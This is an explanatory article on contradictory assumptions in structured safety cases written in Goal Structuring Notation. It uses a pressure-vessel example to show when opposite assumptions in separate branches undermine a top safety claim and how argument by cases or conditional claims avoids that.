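# Contradictory assumptions in structured safety cases: when they are harmless and when they undermine the safety claim

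## What is a structured safety case, and how far does an assumption reach?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for regulators, customers and their own managers in fields such as nuclear power, rail, aviation, oil and gas, defence and medicine. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, a wider term that also covers arguments that a system is secure or reliably available. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, advises people to use the case to make decisions, such as whether to put a system into service and when to retire it. For that purpose, the case has to include the argument, the assumptions about how people will use and manage the system, and the limits beyond which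 the case is no longer valid.

A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the modern form to the 1970s, when the "structured safety case" first required an argument explaining how the design, the checks and the tests combine to make the system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to structure the argument itself as a set of claims. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim is the overall safety statement that the whole case is meant to support. It is too broad to test directly, so the author derives narrower claims from it, and narrower ones from those, until each of the lowest claims rests on a particular piece of evidence, such as an inspection report or a failure analysis. A sub-argument is the part of the case that supports one claim below the top claim.

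An argument cannot support every statement it relies on. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it in that argument. A common one is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards.

Practitioners disagree about whether an assumption needs evidence. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used diagram notation for safety arguments, an assumption is unsupported by definition. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to treat it as one more claim, a "side claim", and to find evidence for it. In their example, three claims about a test procedure support the conclusion that the testing is sound: the method of judging test results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the testing, so they make that a side claim with its own evidence. Contradictory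 assumptions are easier to introduce when no evidence is required, because an author will struggle to find good evidence for two assumptions that cannot both be true.

### The elements of the notation

GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is version 3 of the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which provides six core elements.

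| Element | Symbol | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how sub-goals support a goal | Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Inspection report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A reference to background information, or a statement of it | The list of identified operating hazards |
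| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A deliberately unsupported statement | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for a choice made in the argument | A domain standard permits this approach |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. A SupportedBy arrow, with a solid head, runs from a goal to whatever supports it. An InContextOf arrow, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or a strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. One goal may support several parents.

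The standard's main worked example is the factory press in the table. One strategy under the top goal is to address each operating hazard with its own goal. One of these goals is that the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated. Two sub-goals support it: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage. The cage claim is supported by a claim about the design's protection features, which is supported by an inspection report. A second strategy under the top goal is to argue that the press complies with the applicable safety standards and regulations.

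When a goal has several sub-goals, the safety case's author asserts that the goal is established if all of them are true. This is conjunctive support, in which every sub-goal must hold. The same applies to a goal with two strategies. SCSC's standard requires both lines of argument, so the press case needs both its hazard argument and its compliance argument. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the SCSC working group's summary, stresses that such a group of support links is indivisible.

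### How far each element reaches

The scope of an assumption is the part of the argument to which it applies. In SCSC's standard, an assumption attached to a goal means that the author asserts the goal only where the assumption is true, and it applies to the whole argument beneath that goal. When an assumption is attached to a strategy, the author takes it as true in declaring that the sub-goals are enough to support the parent goal, and it applies to everything that results from the strategy. If a goal has two strategies, an assumption attached to one therefore does not apply to the sub-goals of the other.

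Context has the same reach as an assumption, but a justification applies only to the claim it is attached to. It explains why the author included that claim or worded it a certain way, without changing what the claim means. An author who needs the same justification elsewhere has to restate it or link it again.

Assumptions and context carry downwards automatically, so authors need not repeat them. This keeps diagrams readable, but the conditions on a low-level goal may be several pages away from it. An engineer who opens the press case at the cage claim sees nothing there to show that the claim depends on a definition or an assumption attached near the top, and has to trace the argument upwards to find out.

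The notation has a rule against contradiction. Nothing in the argument supporting a goal should "contradict or undermine the relationship between the goal and the context" attached to it, and a parallel rule covers strategies. The standard states this rule for context but does not repeat it in the paragraphs that define how far an assumption reaches. Even so, an assumption that holds throughout a sub-argument cannot consistently be denied within it.

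### What readers take context to mean

Whether anything contradicts the context depends on what the context asserts, and readers do not agree on that. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined version 1 of the standard, which already contained the rule against contradiction, together with the 1998 doctoral thesis in which Tim Kelly set out the notation. One diagram in the standard attaches the context "Control System Definition" to the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Graydon found three things the author might mean by this:

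- The system in operation matches the definition. The context element is then a claim, and somebody has to check it.
- This is the system the argument is about. That is a clarification and cannot be true or false.
- Here is a document with further details. The effect on the argument is then indeterminate, since a reader could look up anything in it.

A discussion with Kelly brought out another possibility, that the goals below inherit the understanding which the definition creates and not the definition itself.

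Under the standard's guidance, authors should not use context for information that supports the validity of a claim, which rules out reading context itself as a claim. Yet Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon treated context as a claim in a 2011 proposal. In that proposal, attaching a hazard list as context amounts to claiming that it is the hazard list for this system and that it is complete and correct enough for all the reasoning that relies on it. Graydon concluded that the two treatments are incompatible.

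Harm can arise when two people read the same element differently. Suppose reviewers A and B divide a large argument between them. Reviewer A gets the part where the author attaches a hazard list as context, reads this element as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B gets a part lower down, reads the same element as a claim that the list is complete, and assumes that someone has checked it. Nobody has, so the system may go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed. Graydon adds a similar example, in which a reviewer reads the stated operating context as a limit on what the argument covers, while a stakeholder reads it as a confirmed fact about how people will use the system. Both examples are hypothetical, and Graydon traces no accident to this cause. But such misunderstandings can happen without carelessness, because the published definitions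 or established practice would allow each person's reading.

Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms. Every context element takes the form "X : Y", where Y explains the phrase X, and readers judge the argument as if Y replaced X throughout the element's scope. No author may give one term two explanations that apply to the same element. Anything else that people had used context for moves to a more suitable kind of element. In Graydon's reworked argument for an insulin pump, the completeness of the hazard log, which the original had left implicit in a context element, becomes a goal that needs support. These changes make the diagrams wordier, which Graydon accepts for the sake of clarity.

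Graydon's proposal has been only partly adopted. Text for version 2.4 of the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a common data model for assurance cases from the Object Management Group, a standards body, credits Graydon's paper and defines context as a phrase together with its interpretation. GSN did not adopt this definition. Its version 3, which appeared seven years after the paper, still allows a context element to be either a reference or a statement. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026; this is Jessica Kelly, not Tim) finds that GSN's meaning remains largely informal and that the scope and effect of context are still matters of expert judgment.

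### Down a branch, not across

All of these rules apply from an element down through whatever supports it, and none of them compares two branches under the same parent. An assumption attached to one sub-goal applies to the argument beneath it but not to the neighbouring sub-goal, so an author can attach the opposite assumption there without breaking a core rule. Graydon's rule against double explanations has the same limit, since two neighbouring branches may explain the same term differently. Opposite assumptions come into scope together only where the branches share material, because a goal that supports two parents inherits assumptions from both.

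A reviewer can compare branches without being prompted. In the review process in SCSC's standard, the reviewer first identifies the key assumptions, which would supply the list to compare, and later judges whether the premises together are strong enough for the conclusion. But the attributes listed for judging this are coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. They do not include consistency between branches. The closest is dependency, which concerns strands of argument that look independent but share, for example, one flawed model of the system. This is nearly the opposite of the problem with contradictory assumptions, where the strands rest on incompatible models.

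Translating the standard into rules for a computer gives a similar result. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates it sentence by sentence into 58 rules. Under one rule, a goal becomes invalid when an assumption attached to it is invalid. The provision for checking that contexts or assumptions are consistent with one another belongs to the optional extension for modules, which are separately packaged parts of a case. The software also does not verify whether the text inside a box makes sense, so it would not detect two incompatible sentences in neighbouring branches.

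Suppose, then, that a chemical company writes a safety case for a pressure vessel. The vessel has a relief valve, which opens to let out the contents before the pressure can burst the walls. The top claim is that the vessel is acceptably safe to operate at the company's plant, and the author argues for it hazard by hazard, with one sub-argument about overpressure and another about the release of toxic gas. Each hazard must be acceptably controlled for the top claim to hold. The case contains three assumptions:

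- **V1**, in the overpressure argument: the relief valve opens whenever the pressure reaches 8 bar.
- **V2**, in the toxic-release argument: the relief valve never opens in service.
- **V3**, in the hazard analysis: a runaway reaction, one that heats itself faster than the cooling system can remove the heat, takes the pressure above 8 bar.

A company can easily end up with both V1 and V2, because the engineers preventing a burst vessel need a valve that opens, and those protecting the neighbours' air need one that stays shut. V1 applies only to the branch under the overpressure goal, and V2 only to the branch under the toxic-release goal. V3 is easier to overlook. If the author cites the hazard analysis as context, V3 is inside that document, and a reviewer who collects only the ovals marked "A" will find V1 and V2 but miss V3. The whole case still relies on V3, whether or not it has an oval,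 because the author drew both hazard goals from that analysis.

An ordinary GSN diagram of this case would show the top claim with none of the three beside it. Herd and colleagues propose a notation that would make them visible. They read a goal G with an assumption A as the conditional claim "G given A". Unless the author settles A at that point, every parent goal keeps that condition and adds those of its other sub-goals. This prevents what they call "hidden mixing of contexts". If V3 were also written out as an assumption, the company's top claim would read "the vessel is acceptably safe to operate, given V1, V2 and V3".

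## When do assumptions contradict, and what follows?

V1 and V2 are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. V1 requires the valve to open if the pressure reaches 8 bar, and under V2 the valve never opens, so both are true of a vessel whose pressure always stays below 8 bar. Adding V3 makes the assumptions contradictory.

When a batch of chemicals has a runaway reaction, whether each assumption is true of that batch depends only on whether the pressure reaches 8 bar and whether the valve opens, which gives four possible combinations.

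| Does the pressure reach 8 bar? | Does the valve open? | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | False | True |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | False |
| No | No | True | True | False |

Each pair of assumptions is true together in some row: V1 and V3 in the top row, V2 and V3 in the second, and V1 and V2 in the bottom row. The set is therefore pairwise consistent, but it is not jointly consistent because no row has all three true.

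The table covers only a batch that runs away. If no batch ever did, V3 would have nothing to apply to and all three assumptions could be true. So together, V1, V2 and V3 imply that a runaway never happens in service. This is a large claim about the plant, and nobody has written it in the diagram or supported it. It also defeats the purpose of the hazard analysis, which includes runaways because the vessel has to be safe when one happens.

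A contradiction can be harder to find when it involves more than two assumptions. Suppose that ten sub-arguments each assume that a different piece of equipment will use 15 per cent of a backup battery's charge during a power cut. Any six of these assumptions can be true together, since they add up to 90 per cent, but any seven need 105 per cent. A reviewer could therefore compare all 45 pairs and find nothing wrong. Checking every possible group is impractical, because twenty assumptions form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. Instead, the reviewer can check the complete set once to establish whether there is a contradiction, and then examine smaller groups to find which assumptions cause it.

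### Three kinds of inconsistency

Standard logic gives a precise way to describe these cases. Let B stand for the background that the whole case shares, such as its definitions and its hazard analysis. Let A₁ to Aₙ stand for the sets of assumptions behind sub-arguments 1 to n, and g₁ to gₙ for the goals those sub-arguments support. Each sub-argument has the form

B, Aᵢ ⊢ gᵢ

The symbol ⊢ ("entails") means that if everything on its left is true, the statement on its right must be true too. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so "B, A₁ ⊢ ⊥" means that the statements in B and A₁ cannot all be true.

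| Kind | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal inconsistency | B, Aᵢ ⊢ ⊥ for some i | The assumptions of a single sub-argument contradict one another or the background |
| Relative inconsistency | B is consistent with each Aᵢ taken alone, but B, Aᵢ, Aⱼ ⊢ ⊥ for some i and j | Two sub-arguments are each consistent, but their assumptions contradict each other |
| Global inconsistency | B, D ⊢ ⊥, where D is the set of assumptions on which the top claim finally depends | The assumptions behind the top claim cannot all be true |

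What D contains depends on how the sub-arguments combine. In conjunctive support the parent claim needs every goal, so it inherits the assumptions of every goal:

B, A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ g₁ and g₂ and … and gₙ

D is then the union of all the sets, except for any assumptions the author has discharged. Discharging an assumption means ending the conclusion's dependence on it by supporting it, making the conclusion conditional on it, or covering the alternatives. Evidence could not establish both V1 and V2 while V3 is true, because any support for at least one of them must be mistaken.

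The GSN standard treats a group of sub-goals as conjunctive, as does other work on interpreting these diagrams. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, counts a claim as true only if all the claims directly beneath it are true. *PLACIDUS* (2024), on assurance cases for families of related products, uses the same rule and calls a case "deductive" only if every step meets it. Checking every step formally takes a lot of work.

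In the vessel case, B contains V3, A₁ is V1 and A₂ is V2. V3 is compatible with V1 and with V2 separately, so neither sub-argument is internally inconsistent. The two sub-arguments are relatively inconsistent, and because the top claim needs both, the case is globally inconsistent. If V3 belonged instead to a third sub-argument, such as one about the strength of the vessel's walls, no two sub-arguments would contradict each other. The case would still be globally inconsistent, but a reviewer who compared the sub-arguments two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

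### What a contradiction proves

In classical logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this explosion, and the derivation is short:

1. The valve opens during a runaway. (This follows from V1 and V3.)
2. Therefore either the valve opens during a runaway or the vessel is unbreakable. (An "either–or" statement is true if one of its sides is.)
3. The valve does not open during a runaway. (This follows from V2.)
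4. Therefore the vessel is unbreakable.

Each step is valid in classical logic, though some other logics disallow one of them. The same steps could also be used to prove "the vessel will burst tomorrow" instead of "the vessel is unbreakable".

Contradictory premises do practical harm in a safety case because of what validity means. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation in which all its premises are true. When the premises contradict one another, no such situation exists, so the argument is valid whatever its conclusion. Logicians would say that the premises support the conclusion only vacuously.

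Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, separates validity from soundness. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, and only a sound argument establishes something about the world. Rushby calls contradictory premises the "most egregious flaw" to check for once the reasoning is valid.

A contradiction can undermine conclusions that seem unrelated to it. Rushby begins with the textbook argument that Socrates is mortal, because all men are mortal and Socrates is a man. A reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" objects, adding the premise that James Brown is a man and is not mortal. The argument about Socrates is now unsound, because "all men are mortal" cannot be true alongside the new premise. Someone has to find out which premise is false before relying on either conclusion.

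The same applies to the real vessel. At least one of the three assumptions is false during a runaway, and the reader cannot tell which from the argument. If the pressure passes 8 bar, either the valve opens and the toxic-release argument no longer applies, or the valve stays shut and the overpressure argument no longer applies. The vessel might still be safe. For example, a scrubber on the vent might clean the gas, or the walls might be strong enough to hold the pressure. But the company would need a different argument to show that, and this safety case does not contain one.

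### Conditional claims do not clash

Contradictory assumptions do no damage as long as each conclusion stays conditional on its own assumption. Consider two claims:

- If A, then g₁.
- If not A, then g₂.

These claims are consistent. When A and g₁ are both true, the upper claim holds because its conclusion is true, and the lower claim holds because its condition is not met. Since A must be either true or false, the two claims together guarantee that at least one of g₁ and g₂ is true. They do not guarantee both unless someone asserts both A and "not A".

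For a batch whose pressure passes 8 bar, the vessel's two sub-arguments amount to claims of this kind: the vessel does not burst if the valve opens, and no toxic gas escapes through the valve if it stays shut. An engineer could believe both and conclude that the company will avoid at least one of these two accidents, which is useful to know. It would be wrong to drop the conditions and conclude that the company will avoid both.

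The result holds for any number of sub-arguments. Rushby shows that a claim which follows from some premises under an assumption is equivalent to a conditional with the assumption in its "if" part. So "B, Aᵢ ⊢ gᵢ" can become

B ⊢ (if Aᵢ, then gᵢ)

Each sub-argument, taken as a whole, establishes a conditional that follows from the background B alone. If B is consistent, it is true in at least one situation, and all the conditionals are true in that situation too, even if A₁, A₂ and the other assumptions contradict each other. The contradiction causes a problem only when the author also asserts the assumptions, which authors do implicitly whenever they treat g₁ and g₂ as plain facts in arguing for the top claim. Herd and colleagues propose a notation that keeps "given V1" and "given V2" attached to the claims above, which would at least put the contradictory conditions side by side.

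Rushby suggests a rule that would expose some of these contradictions sooner. Some claims make sense only if another claim is true; a statement about y divided by x, for example, is meaningless if x is zero. Rushby would therefore have reviewers judge each claim assuming that all earlier claims in the argument are true. If V1 were written as a claim in the overpressure branch, a reviewer who later reached the toxic-release branch would have to assume V1 when judging V2. GSN's scope rules, by contrast, confine V1 to its own branch.

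Let Sᵢ be the set of situations that the background allows and in which all the assumptions in Aᵢ are true. Sub-argument i guarantees its goal only in those situations.

| Form of support | What the parent claim needs | Where the parent claim has support |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Every goal | The intersection of the sets: situations that every sub-argument covers |
| Alternative | Any one goal | The union of the sets: situations that at least one sub-argument covers |

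If one sub-argument assumes A and another assumes "not A", they have no situations in common, so conjunctive support covers no situations. Alternative support covers every situation that the background allows, because A is either true or false in each. The vessel's safety case cannot use alternative support because its top claim needs both goals. Rushby would keep "or" out of the upper levels of a case because he thinks alternatives belong where evidence supports a claim directly.

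A safety case with consistent assumptions can still leave its top claim unsupported in some situations. Suppose the author deletes V3 to remove the contradiction. V1 and V2 are then both true of batches that never reach 8 bar, and the case supports the top claim for those batches. It gives no support for a runaway batch, the kind that worries the neighbours. The overlap between the sub-arguments has to include every situation in the system's stated use. Contradictory assumptions leave no overlap, but an overlap that is too small can be just as dangerous.

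### Bandur and McDermid's consistency conditions

Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, worked out the conditions that a GSN argument written entirely in formal logic must meet to be free of contradiction. They wanted to find checks that reviewers could apply to ordinary safety cases written in natural language. They do not recommend writing whole safety cases in formal logic, which they consider normally impractical.

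In their reading, a goal is a statement to prove. Context is a set of axioms, which they label Γ (gamma), and assumptions are additional axioms, Φ₁ to Φₘ. A goal G with sub-goals G₁ to Gₙ is correctly supported if it is possible to prove

Γ, G₁, …, Gₙ, Φ₁, …, Φₘ ⊢ G

This test cannot keep contradictions out, because explosion lets a contradictory argument pass it. Bandur and McDermid note that when the sub-goals contradict one another, an attempted proof eventually arrives at a false premise, and the goal is then provable. They therefore add separate conditions:

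- There must be some way of giving values to the quantities in the assumptions that makes all the assumptions true.
- The same must hold for the assumptions and the context taken together.
- The context of a sub-goal must refine the context above it. It may add detail and so rule out some possibilities, but it must leave at least one.
- The contexts of neighbouring sub-goals must be mutually consistent, so that nobody can derive a contradiction from all of them together.

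GSN's core scope rules lack the condition on neighbouring sub-goals. Bandur and McDermid illustrate the condition with a parent context in which x ≥ 0. One sub-goal's context narrows this to x = 1, and another's narrows it to x = 2. Each is a proper refinement of the parent context, but they contradict each other.

An author might have written those two branches to cover two possible values of x. Bandur and McDermid do not allow an author to split an argument into cases across different contexts, because they treat every step as an "and", so the parent goal always depends on both contexts. The author can avoid the problem by moving the values into the goals, as "if x = 1, then …" and "if x = 2, then …", and leaving the shared context at x ≥ 0. The goals are then conditional claims, which do not contradict each other.

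Bandur and McDermid use the terms "internal" and "mutual" consistency, not "relative" and "global". Their definition of "internal" is also broader than the one in the table above, since they call an argument internally consistent when it contains no contradiction anywhere.

From the formal conditions they derive five judgments for people who review cases in ordinary language:

1. A reader can relate each goal to its sub-goals, assumptions and context without adding unstated assumptions.
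2. Context at each level properly refines the context directly above.
3. Context elements on the same level do not refine the parent context in contradictory ways.
4. The assumptions on any one element do not contradict one another.
5. The assumptions on a goal do not contradict the context of that goal.

Read literally, these five judgments would miss the contradiction in the vessel case. V1 and V2 belong to different goals, so judgment 4 does not compare them. Judgment 5 compares V1 with V3 and V2 with V3, and both pairs are consistent. Judgment 3 applies across branches, but it mentions only context, and V1 and V2 are assumptions. Bandur and McDermid's formal version would detect the contradiction, because it merges the assumptions of neighbouring goals with their contexts and requires the whole collection to be consistent. A reviewer who uses the list should therefore apply judgment 3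 to assumptions as well.

Bandur and McDermid do not test these judgments on a real safety case, so it is unknown how many contradictions reviewers would find with them. They also present the list as necessary only for consistency. Arguments in ordinary language often make bigger leaps than a formal proof would, and a case that passes all five judgments can still offer too little support for its top claim.

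### Arguments that fall short of proof

One objection is that this logic is irrelevant because safety arguments are inductive, meaning that their premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Rushby quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced the first developers of safety cases: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Explosion is a feature of deductive logic. A sensible person who receives conflicting reports about Peterson's nationality does not start to believe everything, and on this view a sensible safety assessor would not either.

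The objection is right about explosion, but it does not show that the top claim is supported. In an inductive argument, the step from premises to conclusion is uncertain, but the premises still need to be true. If Peterson is a Dane, Toulmin's argument gives no reason to think that Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Suppose that one sub-argument relies on Peterson being a Swede and another on Peterson not being a Swede. Even if both are strong inductive arguments, a claim that needs both has no support, because one of them must have a false premise.

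Probabilities lead to the same conclusion. In each row of the table for the runaway batch, at most two of V1, V2 and V3 are true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2 and cannot all be above two-thirds. Three reviewers who each see only one branch might still give each assumption a probability of 90 per cent. Someone who then multiplies these figures as though the assumptions were independent will get a 73 per cent chance that all three are true, when the correct figure is zero.

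Rushby goes further and argues that the steps between claims should be deductive after all. The uncertainty then stays at the bottom of the case, where evidence supports the lowest claims. Once the evidence for a claim passes some threshold, the assessor accepts the claim as fact and uses ordinary logic from there. One reason is that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which they cannot do if a step has a gap that another part of the case has to fill. The other is that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step. If certain sub-claims only suggest a conclusion, some missing statement would make them entail it. An author who knows that statement should add it to the argument; otherwise, the author cannot say how much doubt it represents. Rushby adds that the existing sub-claims may need adjusting if they are inconsistent with the new statement. Writing out what a step depends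 on can therefore reveal a hidden contradiction.

Rushby accepts that strictly deductive steps are very hard to write, but argues that assurance itself is hard and that inductive steps only make it look easier. If he is right, the principle of explosion applies in full to the upper part of a safety case.

The threshold does not guarantee that the accepted claims are consistent. Suppose a plant has twenty valves, and the engineers know that exactly one is faulty but not which. For each valve, the claim that it works has a probability of 95 per cent. An assessor with a threshold of 95 per cent would accept all twenty claims, and would be committed to both the claim that every valve works and the claim that one does not. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent does not remove the problem, because the same contradiction arises with a thousand valves.

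## When can sub-arguments cover opposite cases?

Sub-arguments with opposite assumptions can support the same claim if each one establishes it for its own case. This is argument by cases, a standard method of proof in mathematics. For a claim G, an assumption A and a shared background B, it has four steps:

1. Assume A and show G. (B, A ⊢ G)
2. Drop A, assume "not A" and show G again. (B, not A ⊢ G)
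3. Show that there is no other case. (B ⊢ A or not A)
4. Conclude G without assuming either. (B ⊢ G)

Step 3 is automatic in classical logic when the cases are exactly A and "not A". Engineers usually write looser cases, such as "normal operation" and "emergency", and someone must then show that these cover everything the system might do.

Step 4 discharges both assumptions, so their contradiction cannot make the safety case globally inconsistent. The conclusion still depends on anything else that either branch assumed. The support is conjunctive, meaning that the conclusion needs both branches, because each covers only one of the two possibilities. An author can draw this in GSN as one strategy with two sub-goals, "if A, then G" and "if not A, then G".

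### Repairing the vessel's safety case

The vessel's safety case divides the argument by hazard but not by type of batch. Dividing it by both leaves four things to show.

| | The vessel does not burst | No harmful amount of gas reaches the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Batch without a runaway** | The pressure stays below 8 bar, which the walls can hold | The valve stays shut and nothing escapes |
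| **Batch with a runaway** | The valve opens and relieves the pressure | The release goes to a scrubber, which cleans the gas |

The original safety case contained only the top-right and bottom-left arguments. Its toxic-release argument covered ordinary batches and its overpressure argument covered runaways, but the author treated both as covering every batch.

To repair the case, the author replaces V2 ("the relief valve never opens in service") with the narrower assumption that the valve stays shut while the pressure is below 8 bar, which is compatible with V1 and V3. The author must also show, among other things, that ordinary batches stay below 8 bar and that the scrubber can clean the gas as fast as a runaway produces it. These claims may be hard to establish, but they can all be true together.

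### The leaking valve

Now suppose the valve's seal wears out and gas seeps through during an ordinary batch. The runaway argument does not apply because there is no runaway, and the argument for ordinary batches fails because the valve is not fully shut. If the scrubber starts only at 8 bar, the gas reaches the neighbours untreated.

Where the mistake lies depends on how the author wrote the cases. "Runaway" and "no runaway" are exhaustive, but the argument for "no runaway" then rests on a false assumption about the valve. "Runaway with the valve open" and "no runaway with the valve shut" can each have a sound argument, but they are not exhaustive, because they omit the leak and a valve that sticks shut during a runaway. Including the valve's state makes the gap easier to find, since two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers and the author has covered only two.

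A gap is tolerable if it is rare enough. Let R and N be the covered runaway and ordinary batches. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(R) × P(harm given R) + P(N) × P(harm given N) + P(gap)

Suppose one batch in 1,000 is a covered runaway, 1 per cent of those cause harm, and covered ordinary batches cause harm once in a million. The covered cases then contribute about 11 harmful batches per million. If the valve leaks in one batch in 500, the gap contains 2,000 batches per million, and the safety case gives no reason to think any of them harmless. Making the scrubber more reliable would hardly change the total.

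A fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of causes that could produce it, can help to find missing cases. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, propose comparing an argument's assumptions with the relevant branch of the tree to check that they cover every event there. This check cannot find cases that the tree itself omits. Šljivo (2015), in *Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts*, reproduces a tree for a chemical reactor explosion in which one cause is a relief valve that fails to open. Comparing the vessel's safety case with a tree like that would reveal the stuck valve but probably not the leaking one, because a leak does not help to burst a vessel. Finding the leak takes a separate tree for toxic releases.

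### Rules that admit exceptions

Much of a safety argument relies on rules with exceptions, such as "if there is no runaway, the valve normally stays shut". *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (Beirlaen, Heyninck and Straßer, 2017) adds argument by cases with such rules to ASPIC+, a formal framework in which arguments can attack one another's conclusions. A conclusion drawn under one assumption can attack only conclusions drawn under the same assumption, so "the valve is open" in the runaway branch does not attack "the valve is shut" in the ordinary branch. A conclusion that needs neither assumption can attack conclusions in both branches.

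Their work is theoretical and does not discuss safety cases, but one of their examples has the same structure as the leaking valve:

- Every batch either runs away or does not.
- If it does not, the valve is normally shut, and then there is normally no harmful release.
- If it does, the scrubber normally prevents a harmful release.
- An inspector finds a worn seal, so the valve is probably not shut.

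In Beirlaen and colleagues' system, the inspector's finding defeats the whole argument, even though it does not undermine the runaway branch. They call this approach cautious and plan a less cautious version, in which an attack would have to succeed against every branch to defeat the argument. The cautious version suits safety claims better, because the company cannot choose which kind of batch it will get.

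Some other logics merge the rules for the two branches. The merged rule would be that for any batch, normally either the valve is shut or there is no harmful release. A further rule then gives "no harmful release". The worn seal contradicts "the valve is shut" but not "the valve is shut or there is no harmful release", so the conclusion survives. It survives even if the operators confirm that the current batch is not running away, which leaves neither branch to support it. Beirlaen and colleagues regard this result as counter-intuitive. Summing up two branches in a single line of a safety case risks the same error, because the summary omits the step that the inspector's evidence refutes.

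### Modes, times and components

Some assumptions seem to contradict each other only because they omit a detail. "The valve is open" and "the valve is shut" are compatible if they describe different valves, or the same valve at different times. Writing Shut(v, t) for "valve v is shut at time t" makes this explicit. Shut(v, t) contradicts "not Shut(w, u)" only when v and w are the same valve and t and u are the same time. The missing detail can also be the operating mode. For example, a train's doors can be locked while it is moving and unlocked while it stands at a platform.

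Adding these details removes the contradiction, but it also narrows each sub-argument. The author has to check that the sub-arguments together cover every component, time and mode in the system's stated use. Gaps usually occur in the change from one mode to another. After a runaway, for instance, the vessel's relief valve has to close again. It may not seal properly, and the operators may already have switched off the scrubber because the emergency is over. Tests of the valve fully open and fully shut would not reveal this.

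The aircraft braking system studied by Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues has a normal mode, an alternate mode and an emergency brake, and it must issue a braking command within 10 milliseconds (ms) of receiving the pedal signals. The normal mode is allowed 8.1 ms, made up of 4 ms for the control unit, 4 ms for the hydraulics and 0.1 ms for communication. The emergency brake takes up to 1 ms. Both figures are below 10 ms, but neither covers the transition between modes, because they leave out the time needed to detect that the normal mode has failed. If detection took 12 ms, the emergency command would come after 13 ms.

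The design therefore includes a watchdog timer, which starts when the pedal signals arrive. If neither the normal nor the alternate mode has produced a command after 9 ms, the timer activates the emergency brake, which adds at most 1 ms. The revised timing argument shows that the 10 ms limit is met if either the normal mode's components meet their allowances or the timer and the emergency brake meet theirs. The engineers do not need to know why the normal mode failed, but they must show that the same fault cannot also disable the timer or the emergency brake. The limit applies only to when the command is issued, so they also need a separate argument that emergency braking stops the aircraft well enough.

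### Strong and weak contracts

A company that sells one component to many customers cannot know where they will use it, and the customers' systems may differ in incompatible ways. Irfan Sljivo and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden have developed safety contracts for this situation, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about how the component behaves there. *Configuration-aware Contracts*, by Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, points out that a supplier cannot simply list every customer's conditions as assumptions, because no real system could satisfy a contradictory list.

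Their solution is to separate strong contracts from weak ones. A strong contract's assumption A must hold wherever anyone uses the component, and its guarantee G then always applies. A weak contract has an assumption B that may or may not hold, and its guarantee H applies only where B does. Sljivo, Carlson and colleagues, in *Fostering Reuse within Safety-critical Component-based Systems through Fine-grained Contracts*, write the combination as

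A → (G and (B₁ → H₁) and … and (Bₙ → Hₙ))

where the arrow means "if … then". Their example is a component that sends messages and relies on another component to encrypt them. The strong contract is that if encryption always finishes, sending always finishes. One weak contract is that if encryption finishes within 10 ms, using a particular compiler and type of processor, sending finishes within 30 ms. The supplier could add another weak contract for a different processor. The two weak assumptions would be mutually exclusive for a device with a single processor, but both contracts could be true, because each is a conditional claim.

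Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues note in *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse* that a customer's system may satisfy some weak assumptions and be incompatible with others. It may satisfy none, in which case the customer learns nothing about timing from the weak contracts. A list of weak contracts is therefore an argument by cases only if two further conditions hold: A guarantees that at least one of B₁ to Bₙ is true, and each of the guarantees H₁ to Hₙ implies the claim the author wants to establish.

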